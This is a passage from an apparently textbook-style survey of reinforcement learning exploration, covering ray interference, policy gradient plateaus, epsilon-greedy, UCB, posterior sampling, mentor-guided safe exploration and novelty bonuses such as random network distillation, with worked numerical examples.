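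Write g₁ for J₁(1 − J₁) and g₂ for J₂(1 − J₂), the slopes of these two curves. Gradient ascent on J₁ + J₂ raises θ₁ at rate g₁ and θ₂ at rate g₂. The two contexts pull θ₃ in opposite directions, so it changes at rate g₁ − g₂. Combining these rates gives the learning equations:

dJ₁/dt = g₁(2g₁ − g₂) and dJ₂/dt = g₂(2g₂ − g₁)

Performance in context 1 gets worse whenever g₂ is more than twice g₁. Suppose J₁ starts at 5 per cent and J₂ at 20 per cent, and the learner uses a step size of 0.1. J₂ reaches 90 per cent after about 110 steps. Meanwhile, J₁ falls to a low of about 0.8 per cent and doesn't reach 50 per cent until about step 1,500. Without the shared parameter, it would get there in about 250 steps.

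The learner recovers slowly because it depends on its own data. In context 1, it takes the right action with probability J₁. It receives a reward only when it does so, and the resulting update is ∇log J₁. The average update is therefore J₁ ∇log J₁, which equals ∇J₁. A supervised learner would see the right answer every time, so its update would always be ∇log J₁. A parameter such as θ₁ therefore changes at a rate of J₁(1 − J₁) in reinforcement learning and 1 − J₁ in supervised learning. If J₁ is 1 per cent, the reinforcement learner moves a hundred times more slowly, because it produces a useful example only once in a hundred attempts.

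With supervised learning, the equation for context 1 becomes

dJ₁/dt = g₁(1 + J₂ − 2J₁)

The shared parameter still causes a conflict, but J₁ now rises whenever it is below one half, whatever happens in context 2.

Schaul and colleagues compared four settings, starting each run with low performance and recording the slowest progress along the way.

| Setting | Shared parameters | Learner's policy produces the data | Result |
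|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary policy gradient | Yes | Yes | 20 per cent of runs slowed to a rate of 10⁻⁵ or less |
| Separate parameters for each context | No | Yes | Ray interference disappeared |
| Data from uniformly random actions | Yes | No | Ray interference disappeared |
| Supervised learning | Yes | No | Ray interference disappeared |

Either using separate parameters for each context or adding a little data from outside the learner's policy was enough to keep rarely visited states being learned. With separate parameters, learning from a very low starting point is still slow, but progress in one context no longer lowers performance in the other. If 10 per cent of the actions are random, the learner keeps producing some useful examples even when its policy alone would almost never produce them.

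The plateaus were worse when there was more to learn. With eight contexts and eight actions, the learner typically mastered about three contexts and then learned the rest one at a time, and each plateau took exponentially longer to escape than the one before. Schaul and colleagues suggest, as one explanation, that performance on the last contexts falls throughout the earlier stages, so the learner starts on them far below its initial performance.

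All of these plateaus end if the updates are exact, because a softmax never reduces a probability to zero. In the two-context example, learning stops completely only where J₁ and J₂ are each exactly 0 or 1.

These experiments are deliberately simple, with no sequences of decisions and no random rewards. Schaul and colleagues think the effect may explain some plateaus in Atari games such as Ms Pac-Man, where a player must learn both to avoid ghosts and to eat them, but they didn't test this. They acknowledge that many complex tasks show no plateaus. The effect could be stronger in tasks with many states, because there the policy also influences which contexts the learner meets.

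A flat learning curve isn't enough to diagnose ray interference, because plateaus can have other causes. *Preventing Learning Stagnation in PPO by Scaling to 1 Million Parallel Environments* (2026) traces plateaus in PPO, a widely used policy gradient method, to the policy changing too much between rounds of data collection and jumping back and forth around a local optimum. Collecting more data for each update or limiting the change in the policy removes these plateaus. To check for ray interference, Schaul and colleagues recommend training a separate network for each part of the task or fixing the data distribution, and seeing whether the plateaus disappear.

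### What a small gradient says about a policy

In most optimisation problems, a gradient near zero suggests that the search has arrived at a peak of some kind. Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues (2019), in *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods*, worked out when this inference is safe for a policy. If the policy has a separate probability for every action in every state, its shortfall from the best policy is at most

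max_s [ d*(s) / d_π(s) ] × G

Here d*(s) is the share of time the best policy spends in state s, and G is the largest improvement that the gradient predicts for any change of policy.

On the two-state plateau, the best policy spends all its time at j and the learner spends about 10⁻⁷ of its time there, a ratio of about 10⁷. Learning to stay at j would gain 1 point per step, but the gradient multiplies this gain by the learner's share of visits, which reduces it to about 10⁻⁷. Multiplying the reduced gain by the ratio gives 1, the difference between the best average reward of 2 and the learner's 1.

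Calculating this ratio requires the best policy, which is unknown during training. Agarwal and colleagues therefore give another version of the bound that replaces d_π(s) with μ(s), the probability that a training episode begins in state s. They call the largest value of d*(s)/μ(s) the *distribution mismatch coefficient*. If episodes begin in any of N states with equal probability, the coefficient is at most N. If they all begin in one state, it can be infinite, and the bound then guarantees nothing. Choosing where episodes begin can remove the problem if the environment allows that choice. For the simplest form of gradient ascent, the number of updates needed for the guarantee grows with the square of the coefficient.

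Agarwal and colleagues also proved that some such condition is necessary. They describe a chain of H + 2 states, each with four actions, only one of which leads towards a reward at the far end. If the policy takes that action with probability above zero but below 1/4 in every state, and the chain is long enough, the gradient is at most (1/3)^(H/4). When H is 600, this is less than 10⁻⁷¹, while the policy's return is at least 75 points below the best possible.

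In the corridor, the learner lacked the data to estimate its gradient. In the chain, even the exact gradient is useless in practice. Adding 10⁻⁷¹ to a probability of 0.2 in standard double precision leaves it at 0.2, so learning that is merely slow in theory stops completely on a computer. The theorem concerns methods that follow the gradient, and Agarwal and colleagues point out that algorithms designed to explore can solve the chain with a moderate number of samples.

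For softmax policies with exact gradients, they proved that gradient ascent always reaches the best policy eventually if every state has some chance of starting an episode. They left open whether this holds when some states can't start an episode, because visits to a state might become rare so quickly that learning there never finishes. They also conjectured that convergence could be exponentially slow even when it is certain. A later paper, cited in *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape* (2026), confirms this conjecture in its title, *Softmax policy gradient methods can take exponential time to converge*.

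With softmax policies, the gradient also vanishes when the policy almost never takes a good action, even if episodes start in every state. Agarwal and colleagues proved that learning converges at a reasonable speed with an added penalty that grows without limit as any action's probability approaches zero, though the number of updates still depends on the mismatch coefficient. The guarantee for the natural gradient doesn't depend on this coefficient when the advantages are exact and the policy has a separate score for every action in every state. But when the policy shares parameters across states and the learner estimates values from samples, the guarantee again depends on how well the training data cover the states that matter.

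### Why the gradient misses changes that need several steps

The value Q_π(s, a) in the gradient formula is the expected return when the learner takes action a once and then goes back to its current policy. DeWeese and Qu call this short-sighted in *Revisiting Policy Gradients for Restricted Policy Classes* (2026), because some changes increase reward only if the learner keeps them up for several steps.

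One example has two states, left and right. Changing state costs 2, staying on the left costs 1 and staying on the right is free. The policy can't distinguish between the states, so it chooses right with the same probability θ in both. With a discount factor of 0.8, a learner that starts on the left and always chooses left has a total discounted cost of 5. If it chose right once and then always chose left, the total would rise to 6.8, because it would change state twice and then stay on the left. If it always chose right, the total would be only 2.

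The gradient at θ = 0 reflects the 6.8 and not the 2. If the learner raises θ from 0 to a tiny ε, the probability of one move to the right is proportional to ε, but the probability of two is proportional to ε². The gradient measures only the part proportional to ε, so it omits the effect of several moves in a row. In DeWeese and Qu's example, a learner that starts with θ below about 0.32 moves to 0 and stays there. This happens even though the gradient is exact and episodes can start in either state, because the policy has to use the same probability in both.

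A policy with a separate choice for every state can also fail permanently if it never visits some states. In another of their examples, seven squares lie in a row and the learner starts on the fourth. The reward per step is 1 on the first square, −3 on the fifth and sixth (the "moat"), and 20 on the seventh. With a discount factor of 0.9, always going left gives a total discounted reward of 7.29, and always going right gives 140.67.

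Suppose the learner always goes left. If it went right once from the fourth square, it would enter the moat, turn round because its policy there is also to go left, and earn only 3.2. No other single change on the squares it visits would help either. It can't learn to keep going right inside the moat because it never visits those squares, so their gradient is exactly zero. As in the stay/go example, the failure is permanent because a probability has reached zero. A softmax policy would keep a small chance of crossing, but Agarwal and colleagues' guarantee of eventual success still wouldn't apply because all episodes begin on one square.

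DeWeese and Qu propose a *k-step policy gradient*. The learner draws one choice for every state and keeps to those choices for k steps before drawing again, so the gradient compares whole sequences of behaviour. In their calculations, k = 3 is enough to remove the trap in the left–right example, and k = 6 is enough for the moat. They also proved that, at any point where this method gets stuck, its result differs from that of the best deterministic policy by at most 8γᵏ/(1 − γ) times the largest single-step cost or reward. For the moat, that bound doesn't fall below 1 point until k reaches 71, far more than the 6 steps that were enough in the calculations.

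The method has so far been theoretical, with examples small enough to calculate exactly. Its simplest form needs a weight for every possible set of choices. The seven squares allow 3⁷ = 2,187 sets, and the number grows exponentially with the number of states.

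## Exploration by random actions, optimism and posterior sampling

In the examples so far, learners miss good options and whole regions of their environment because they choose actions by predicted reward alone. The main exploration methods change this by having the learner add randomness to its choices, treat poorly tested actions as if they were good, or act on a random draw from its beliefs.

The earlier choice between two options shows how these exploration methods differ. Option A gives a known reward of 0.5, and option B gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.6 and otherwise 0. A greedy learner that tried B once and then kept choosing it until its average reward fell below 0.5 abandoned B permanently in two cases out of three.

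### Random actions

An *epsilon-greedy* learner picks an option at random with probability ε and otherwise takes the one with the highest average reward so far. If there are two options, A and B, and ε is 0.1, a learner that currently prefers A still tries B once every 20 steps on average.

This is enough to bring the learner back to B. When the learner stops preferring B, B's failures outnumber its successes by one. Each trial of B narrows that gap by 0.2 on average, so closing it takes five trials, or about 100 steps. The learner may stop preferring B again later, but this happens only twice in total on average, so it spends about 200 steps wrongly preferring A and loses about 19 points.

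Even after settling on B, however, the learner still takes A at random on one step in 20. This loses an average of 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005 points a step, or 500 points over 100,000 steps. A smaller ε reduces this loss but delays the switch to B. With ε at 0.02, the learner loses about 100 points before the switch and about 100 after it. With ε at 0.01, it loses about 200 before and about 50 after.

A fixed ε makes regret grow in proportion to time. Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer proved in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem* (2002) that regret grows only logarithmically if ε shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of steps so far. Because the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … has no limit, the learner never stops testing B. If ε shrank as 1/n², the learner would make only finitely many random tests and could still get stuck.

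The 1/n schedule requires a lower bound on the gap between the best option and the next best. With two options and a gap of 0.1, the learner chooses at random for roughly the first 1,000 steps. Auer and colleagues compared several methods on seven problems. A well-tuned schedule nearly always did best, but its performance dropped quickly with poor tuning, and no single setting worked reasonably well on all seven.

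Softmax choice, or *Boltzmann exploration*, picks each option with probability proportional to exp(Q/τ), where Q is the option's estimated value and τ is a temperature. The learner often tries options whose estimates are close to the best and rarely tries those that look much worse. If τ is 0.1 and B's estimate is 0.4, the learner picks B 27 per cent of the time. If B has failed its only trial, its estimate is 0 and the learner picks it about once in 149 steps. The rule treats an average of 0 from one trial the same as an average of 0 from a thousand. Even a learner whose estimates are both correct still takes A, the worse option, 27 per cent of the time at this temperature.

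An *entropy bonus* has a similar effect. Entropy measures how random a policy is:

H = −Σ_a π(a) ln π(a)

It is zero for a policy that always takes the same action and highest when all actions are equally likely. For a single decision, the policy that maximises expected reward plus β times the entropy is exactly softmax with temperature β. Policy gradient methods often include such a bonus, since the policy's own randomness is usually all the exploration they have. In the stay/go example, where staying was worth 1 and going at first only 0.3, a learner with β at 0.2 on the first decision would still go about 3 per cent of the time, so it would keep practising the second decision. (Entropy bonuses for language models come up later.)

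### Why random actions seldom lead far

Wen and Van Roy (2013), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Deterministic Systems with Value Function Generalization*, describe a chain of N states like Kakade and Langford's corridor, but with one action in each direction and episodes of only N steps. The only reward is at the right end, so a learner starting at the left end has to go right N − 1 times in a row.

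If all predictions start at zero, both actions look equally good in every state, so epsilon-greedy and softmax learners choose each with probability 1/2. An episode succeeds with probability 2^−(N−1), so the first reward takes 2^(N−1) episodes on average, or about a million for 21 states and 10¹⁵ for 51. If moving left earned a tiny, distracting reward, an epsilon-greedy learner with ε at 0.1 would go right with probability 0.05 at each step, and the 21-state chain would take about 10²⁶ episodes.

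The base of the exponential grows with the number of actions. *Is Q-learning Provably Efficient?* (Jin, Bubeck and colleagues, 2018) gives a version with A actions and episodes of H steps, in which epsilon-greedy Q-learning needs on the order of A^(H/2) episodes if its predictions start at zero.

Deep networks show the same weakness. In *Random Latent Exploration for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mahankali, Hong and colleagues (2024) trained several learners without reward in a 50 × 50 grid divided into four rooms with narrow openings. After 2.5 million steps, a PPO learner, which explores only by sampling from its own policy, was still visiting mainly the room where it started. Learners that added noise to their network's weights or earned bonuses for novelty often reached the other rooms. But the paper also notes that neither noise nor bonuses consistently perform best across benchmarks,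 because many tasks don't require the learner to go far.

### Optimism

An optimistic learner adds a bonus to the estimate of each option and picks the highest total. In the rule UCB1, from Auer and colleagues, the total for an option is

average payoff + √(2 ln t / n)

where t is the number of steps so far and n the number of times the learner has tried that option. (UCB stands for upper confidence bound.) The bonus comes from a confidence interval. For any given t and n, the probability that the total lies below the option's true value is at most t⁻⁴.

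Option A's value is known, so only B needs a bonus. If B fails its first trial, its average is 0, but its bonus soon exceeds 1 and the learner tries it again. If B kept failing, the learner would not turn to A until B had failed 27 times in a row. If B succeeds 60 per cent of the time, the chance of it failing its first 27 trials is about 2 in 100 billion.

The learner never abandons an option permanently, because ln t has no upper limit. Suppose B has succeeded in 150 of 500 trials, so its average is 0.3, and the learner leaves it alone as long as its bonus is below 0.2. During that time n stays at 500 but ln t keeps growing. At about step 22,000 the bonus reaches 0.2, and the learner tries B once more. If that trial fails, the next comes about 1,800 steps later, and the waits get longer after that.

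The learner loses the most by persisting when B really is worse. If B gives a reward only 40 per cent of the time, the learner tries it on every step until n reaches about 200 ln t, at roughly step 1,450. By step 100,000 it has tried B about 2,300 times and lost 230 points, whereas the greedy learner lost half a point on average before dropping a bad B. Some of this loss is unavoidable. Lai and Robbins proved in 1985 that any rule that does well on all problems of this kind must keep testing inferior options, with the number of trials growing logarithmically. Here that means about 50 ln t trials, a quarter of what UCB1 makes.

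Each inferior option adds at most 8 ln T/Δ, plus a small constant, to UCB1's regret after T steps, where Δ is the gap between that option and the best one. For a gap of 0.1, the bound is about 920 points after 100,000 steps, more than the 200 or so lost with a well-chosen fixed ε. After 10 million steps, the bound is still only about 1,290, while the learner with ε at 0.02 has lost 10,000. UCB1 also works without advance knowledge of the gap.

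### Optimism over many steps

A learner can estimate a model of its environment, plan as if the model were exact, collect data with the resulting policy and repeat. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* that this procedure lacks exploration, as does choosing greedily between two options. The remedy is to plan with a model that errs toward optimism.

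R-max (Brafman and Tennenholtz, 2002) begins by assuming that every action in every state returns the highest possible reward. Once the learner has tried an action in a state a set number of times, it replaces that assumption with what it observed. It always follows the best policy for its current model, so it either earns near-optimal reward or heads for something it hasn't tested enough. The delivery robot would find the footbridge within three trips, since there are only three routes and one trial is enough to learn the reward of each. R-max reaches near-optimal average reward in a number of steps that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem.

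Jin and colleagues built optimism into Q-learning, which has no model to plan with. All predictions start at H, the most that an episode of H steps can earn if each step pays at most 1. On the *t*-th visit to an action in a state, the learner updates its prediction by

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α_t) Q(s, a) + α_t [r + V(s′) + b_t]

where V(s′) is its best prediction for the next state, capped at H, and b_t is a bonus proportional to √(H³/t), apart from a logarithmic factor. Because the bonus is part of the target, it spreads backwards. An uncertain action ten steps away raises the predictions for the nine steps that lead to it, and the learner travels there on purpose.

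The step size α_t is (H + 1)/(H + t) rather than the usual 1/t. With episodes of ten steps, it is 0.1 at the hundredth visit instead of 0.01. Early targets contain poor predictions for later states, and the larger step size reduces their influence on the current estimate. Jin and colleagues call this choice essential for avoiding regret that grows exponentially with H.

With S states, A actions, episodes of length H and T total steps, the algorithm's regret is at most on the order of √(H⁴SAT), ignoring logarithms. Doubling the episode length multiplies this bound by four, whereas it squares the number of episodes that epsilon-greedy needs on the hard example. A version with a finer bonus improves the bound to √(H³SAT) once T is large, and no algorithm can beat √(H²SAT). According to Chen and colleagues, model-based optimism can now match this limit for any amount of data. It is still unknown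 whether model-free methods can do the same while still saving memory.

All these guarantees assume a table with an entry for every state and action. Optimistic starting values cut the regret on Wen and Van Roy's chain from exponential to linear in the number of states, but they warn that a wrong generalisation can turn an optimistic estimate into a pessimistic one. In the two-outcome example with five states, fitting D's value would wipe out any optimism about C in this way. Wen and Van Roy's own algorithm keeps every value function in a given class that fits the data so far, and acts on the highest value any of them allows. If the class contains the true value function and the environment is deterministic, the number of poor episodes depends on the complexity of the class, not on the number of states. (In large environments a learner rarely meets the same state twice, so counting visits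 no longer works. Novelty bonuses address that problem.)

### Posterior sampling

*Posterior sampling*, also called Thompson sampling after a 1933 paper, starts from a prior over possible environments. The learner draws one environment at random from its current beliefs, acts in the way that would be best in that environment, and updates its beliefs based on the result.

Suppose the learner starts by treating every success rate for B as equally likely. After one failure, it still gives B a 25 per cent chance of being better than A, so it draws a rate above 0.5 and tries B one time in four. After 40 successes in 100 trials, it would try B about one time in 43. The probability never reaches zero, so the learner never gives up B permanently. The earlier Bayesian learner dropped B for good while still giving it a 40 per cent chance of being better. A posterior sampler with the same beliefs would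 try B on 40 per cent of its steps.

The rules react very differently to a first failure.

| Rule | Average wait for B's second trial if the first fails | Long-run loss per step if B is better |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | It never comes | 0.1 |
| Epsilon-greedy, ε = 0.1 | 20 steps | 0.005 |
| Softmax, τ = 0.1 | 149 steps | 0.027 |
| UCB1 | 1 step | Falls towards 0 |
| Posterior sampling, uniform prior | 4 steps | Falls towards 0 |

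For tasks with many steps, *(More) Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Posterior Sampling* (Osband, Van Roy and Russo, 2013) analyses a learner that draws one model of the environment at the start of each episode and follows the best policy for that model until the episode ends. Keeping the same model throughout the episode helps the learner reach distant rewards. For example, a learner on the 21-state chain might earn a small reward near the start and believe there is a 10 per cent chance of a large one at the far end. If it draws once per episode, it heads for the far end in one episode out of ten and gets there. If it drew again at every step, it would have to draw the same unlikely hypothesis 20 times in a row, which has a probability of 10⁻²⁰.

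The guarantee holds because, given the data so far, the true environment and the sampled one have the same probability distribution. The best achievable reward is therefore the same in both on average, so the learner's expected regret in an episode equals the average amount by which the sampled model overestimates the chosen policy's reward. Following that policy produces data about the same predictions, which restores corrective feedback on the errors that cause regret.

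How fast posterior sampling's regret grows was an open question until recently. Osband and colleagues proved a bound that exceeded the theoretical limit by a factor that depends on the number of states. *Minimax-Optimality of Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning* (Goo and Hong, 2026) proves that the unmodified algorithm's regret over K episodes grows no faster than √(SAH³K) for any prior, ignoring logarithms and a term that matters only early on. No algorithm can do better for every prior. *Why is Posterior Sampling Better than Optimism for Reinforcement Learning?* (2016) reports that posterior sampling far outperformed an optimistic algorithm called UCRL2 in simulations.

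These bounds are averages over environments drawn from the learner's prior. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) cautions that the learner may still do badly in particular hard environments, and describes methods that combine posterior sampling with optimism and have worst-case guarantees. The posterior can also be difficult to calculate, as Goo and Hong acknowledge, and for a large neural network the calculation is infeasible.

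Deep learning practitioners approximate the posterior with an *ensemble*. They train several value networks from different starting parameters, often on different random samples of the data. At the start of each episode, they pick one network and follow its greedy policy until the episode ends. The networks' value estimates tend to differ more where data are scarce, so practitioners use the spread of these estimates as a measure of uncertainty.

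However, resampling the data is not enough on its own. If B's only trial failed, every random sample of B's record contains only that failure, and all the networks avoid B. The networks also need different starting predictions, so that some may still favour B, and there must be enough networks to make this likely. If each of ten networks independently has a 25 per cent chance of still favouring B, there is about a 6 per cent chance that none does, in which case the ensemble never tries B again.

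Mahankali and colleagues also have the learner commit to one random draw for each episode, but it draws a random vector instead of sampling from a posterior. The vector defines a small extra reward for every state, and the policy receives the vector as an input, so the learner pursues a different arbitrary goal in each episode. In the four-room grid, its visits spread across all the rooms, and its combined score over 57 Atari games was higher than those of the noise and novelty methods in the comparison.

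### Wrong predictions and starved states

All three families prevent the robot's kind of mistake, in which a false prediction persists because the learner never tests it. They differ more in how they treat starved states. Random actions guarantee some practice in states close to the learner's usual path. In the stay/go example, an epsilon-greedy learner chooses "go" at least ε/2 of the time, so its skill in the second state keeps improving. But the guaranteed amount of practice in a state shrinks exponentially with the number of unusual actions needed to reach it.

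A learner using optimism or posterior sampling can explore distant states efficiently, but it seeks them out only while they might be worth reaching. Once it has learned that the park is a poor route, it rarely goes there. If states share parameters, training on other states can then overwrite what it learned about the park.

A learner can instead explore for coverage alone. Hopkins, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *From Generative to Episodic*, make use of an earlier result about optimistic Q-learning with every reward set to zero, so that only the bonuses guide it. After K episodes it has sampled each state at least

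K δ(s)² / (H²SA)

times, where δ(s) is the highest probability with which any policy reaches state s. The learner's current preferences don't appear in this formula. On the chain, some policy reaches every state with certainty, so the formula gives about one visit per 18,500 episodes for 21 states and one per 265,000 for 51, compared with one per million and one per 10¹⁵ for coin tossing. States that no policy can reach often remain poorly sampled, but Hopkins and colleagues explain that the learner can ignore them at little cost, since they hardly affect any policy's total reward.

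### Mistakes that can't be undone

So far, a failed test has only slightly reduced the learner's reward. Most theory assumes that the environment is *ergodic*, meaning the learner can get from any state to any other, so it can recover from every mistake. This assumption fails for a robot that can drive into a river, because it can't recover from that mistake.

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, studied what happens without this assumption. They call a learner *strongly asymptotically optimal* if, in every environment that a computer could simulate, the value of its policy approaches the best value available from its current position. A learner that has fallen into a trap still meets this standard, because nothing better is possible from inside the trap.

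Cohen and colleagues' theorem assumes that no course of action in the true environment leads to near-maximal rewards for ever. Under that assumption, with probability 1, any given event either happens or becomes inaccessible. If the event is the learner's destruction, the learner either destroys itself or eventually has no recognisable opportunity to do so, a condition they call incapacitation.

The proof first shows that such a learner must try everything over and over. Suppose it has jumped off a bridge nine times and never jumps again. Some computable environment matches everything it has seen but gives maximal rewards for ever after the tenth jump. In that environment the learner would fall short of the optimum for ever, which contradicts the definition. The same argument applies to every later jump. If each attempt carries at least a 0.1 per cent risk of destruction, the learner has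 at most about a 37 per cent chance of surviving 1,000 attempts and a 0.005 per cent chance of surviving 10,000.

A slightly weaker result holds for learners that approach the optimum only on average over time, including a version of posterior sampling for general environments. The dogmatic prior kept AIXI to its routine, but a posterior sampler with the same prior would draw a more forgiving environment about one time in 21, so it would eventually depart from the routine, whether or not the predicted punishment was real.

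The theorem doesn't establish how soon disaster occurs, and it depends on requiring the learner to succeed in every computable environment. A learner that can rule out some environments beforehand need not test them. A learner may also decide to stop exploring. In an example from Cohen and colleagues, one action always gives a reward of 0.5, and another gives either 0 for ever, or 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on. With a discount factor of 0.9 and their choice of prior, one early test of the second action raises the expected value from 0.5 to 0.5875. If a test at step 100 gives 0, the probability that the second action will always give 0 rises to at least 102/103. Another test is then worth at most 0.46, so the learner never makes one. It may miss the higher reward, but Cohen and colleagues consider this behaviour reasonable given the risks of exploring.

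### Safer exploration

A learner can let someone else explore. Cohen and colleagues designed a learner called Mentee that maximises expected reward under its current beliefs but sometimes hands control to a mentor. The more it expects to learn from watching, the more likely it is to hand over control. They proved that the probability of handing over control falls to zero and that Mentee's performance eventually at least matches the mentor's. The mentor may be a person or an existing policy that is safe but mediocre, which the learner can fall back on whenever it is unsure.

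They tested Mentee on a 10 × 10 grid in which each square had a 20 per cent chance of containing a trap that deducted 30 points at every step from then on. The mentor knew where the traps were and otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee earned more on average than the mentor or any of three asymptotically optimal learners, which explored until they fell into traps. It deferred to the mentor on about 7 per cent of steps. The guarantee covers only Mentee's exploration, so it can still walk into a trap while pursuing reward if it generalises badly from what it has seen.

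A stricter rule, which Cohen and colleagues attribute to Kosoy, allows the learner to take an action in a state only after the mentor has taken it there. If the mentor always has some chance of choosing the best action, total regret is finite. But the rule requires that the number of states be limited and that the learner can recognise a state when it recurs.

People can also watch and step in. In some designs the learner asks for help when nothing it knows resembles its current state, and in others a teacher blocks dangerous actions. Blocking interferes least with a learner that is otherwise doing well, but it works only if the teacher recognises the danger in time. Cohen and colleagues suspect that in complex environments a mentor may avoid some disastrous sequences of actions merely because they are unfamiliar, without being able to identify them as dangerous.

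A learner without a mentor can take only actions that will probably let it return to its current state, or it can stay in states similar to those it has already visited. A robot following the first rule could cross a footbridge that it can cross back, but would stay out of the river. Such limits give up any reward that the learner can reach only by going somewhere it can't return from. They also rely on the learner's predictions about places it hasn't been, and they offer little protection if it keeps exploring indefinitely, because even an action with a 99.9 per cent chance of return carries a 0.1 per cent risk each time.

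## Novelty bonuses and chosen starting states

The visit counts that guide optimistic learners are of little use in a video game, where exactly the same screen may never appear twice. Practitioners can instead add a reward for novelty, which draws the learner towards unfamiliar states, or start training episodes in those states.

### From counts to pseudo-counts

A learner that can count its visits to each state may receive a bonus of β/√N(s) on top of the reward in state s, where N(s) is the number of visits so far and β scales the bonus. The formula uses a square root because the typical error of an average of N observations shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. With β at 1, the bonus is 1 on the first visit, 0.5 on the fourth and 0.1 on the hundredth.

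Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, extended this idea to screens that never repeat exactly. They used a density model, which assigns each possible screen a probability based on the screens seen so far. Let ρ be the probability of a screen before the model trains on it, and ρ′ the probability afterwards. If these were simple frequencies, ρ would be N̂/n̂ and ρ′ would be (N̂ + 1)/(n̂ + 1), where n̂ is the total count. Solving for N̂ gives the *pseudo-count*:

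N̂ = ρ(1 − ρ′) / (ρ′ − ρ)

If the probability rises from 0.010 to 0.012, the pseudo-count is about 5, even if that exact screen has never appeared before. If it rises from 0.0001 to 0.005, the pseudo-count is about 0.02, so the screen counts as new.

The density model has to learn more slowly as data accumulate, as *Count-Based Exploration with Neural Density Models* (2017) discusses. If each new screen moved the model's probabilities 1 per cent of the way towards that screen, no pseudo-count could ever exceed 99, and the bonus would never fade away.

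Bellemare and colleagues tested the bonus on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game whose first level has 24 rooms full of traps. Most published agents scored close to zero on it. After 50 million frames, a DQN with the bonus regularly got through 15 rooms, and one run was consistently scoring 6,600 points by 100 million frames.

### Curiosity and random network distillation

Prediction error can also indicate novelty. The intrinsic curiosity module uses a network to predict features of the next screen from the current screen and the action. The bonus is the squared prediction error, which tends to fall as the learner gathers experience of a region. *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* (Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues, 2019) compares several bonuses, including this one.

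But *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) lists other reasons for bad predictions, including randomness, a model that is too simple or lacks necessary information, and training that fails to find the best fit. A network that correctly gives a coin toss a 50 per cent chance of heads still has a squared error of 0.25 on every toss. A learner with a prediction-error bonus could therefore watch coin tosses or television static for ever. Researchers call this the *noisy-TV problem*.

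Burda and colleagues' method, *random network distillation* (RND), replaces the next screen with an arbitrary but fixed prediction target. A *target network* with random, frozen parameters turns each screen into a list of numbers. A *predictor network* learns to reproduce those numbers. The correct answer depends only on the screen, so no chance event affects it, and the predictor is able to represent it. One training step goes as follows:

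1. The current policy plays 128 steps in each of 128 parallel games.
2. Both networks process every new screen, after rescaling. The squared distance between their outputs is the bonus, which the program divides by a running measure of how much the bonus returns vary.
3. One value function predicts future points and another predicts future bonuses. PPO uses their sum to make actions more likely if they led to more points or novelty than predicted.
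4. The predictor trains on the new screens, which lowers the bonus for similar screens next time.

Suppose the target network outputs (0.8, −0.3) for a screen and the predictor outputs (0.2, 0.1). Before rescaling, the bonus is 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52. If training halves both errors, the bonus on the next visit is 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.13.

The learner has separate value functions for points and novelty bonuses because it counts future points only until the current game ends, but counts future bonuses across games. If it stopped counting bonuses at the end of a game, it might avoid a risky jump that could lead to a new room. If it counted points across games, it could learn to collect an easy reward near the start, lose on purpose and repeat.

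Burda and colleagues trained learners for about 2 billion frames per game. They compared RND with plain PPO and with a method that gave a bonus for errors in predicting the next screen. The two bonus methods differed only in the bonus.

| Game | PPO, no bonus | Next-screen prediction error | RND | Average human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 2,497 | 400 | 8,152 | 4,753 |
| Venture | 0 | 1,712 | 1,859 | 1,188 |
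| Private Eye | 105 | 33 | 8,666 | 69,571 |
| Gravitar | 3,426 | 3,371 | 3,906 | 3,351 |
| Pitfall! | 0 | 0 | −3 | 6,464 |

The learner with the next-screen bonus scored only 400 points on Montezuma's Revenge because it had found a "noisy TV", a source of randomness that kept earning it the bonus. The game sometimes repeated the previous action at random, so a learner standing at a doorway couldn't predict which room the next screen would show. The learner ended up going back and forth between two rooms.

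### How bonuses fail

One remedy for noise is to reward learning progress, the drop in prediction error, instead of the error. A coin toss then brings no reward once the learner has learned the odds. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) takes this approach, although Burda and colleagues caution that measures of progress tend to require a lot of computation at scale.

Noise can also attract learners with other kinds of bonus. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) describes a machine with an alarm that rings once after an unknown delay, or never. The learner's first choice commits it for good to either inspection or play. If it picks inspection, it finds out whether the alarm is ever going to ring, but from then on it sees only a blank display. Play keeps the display showing digits and colours that follow a known random rule and reveal nothing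 about the alarm. Inspection gives strictly more information, because the learner could simulate the display.

But a count bonus favours play. Suppose there are four symbols, and the learner earns a bonus of 1/√N the Nth time it sees any one of them. Over 10,000 steps, play with random button presses yields about 365 in bonuses, while inspection yields about 200 because nearly every observation is the blank symbol. Viteri and colleagues proved that every optimal policy skips inspection when this bonus is summed over 64 or more steps. Bonuses for surprising observations, and for the ability to influence future observations, also favour play. Rewarding the total information gained about which world is the true one avoids this error if the number of possible worlds is finite and the learner gives each a nonzero initial probability.

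A bonus can also fade before the learner has mastered the region it leads to. In the stay/go example, staying was worth 1 and going was at first worth only 0.3. Suppose the learner picks whichever action looks better and gets a bonus of 1/√N on its Nth visit to the second state. Going looks worth 1.3 the first time and 1.01 the second, but only 0.89 the third, so the learner stops going after two visits. Unlike the bonus in an upper-confidence rule, 1/√N doesn't grow while the learner stays away, so the learner never returns. At the earlier step size, it would need about 35 visits before going was worth more than staying without a bonus. Tripling the bonus would keep the learner visiting long enough to reach that point.

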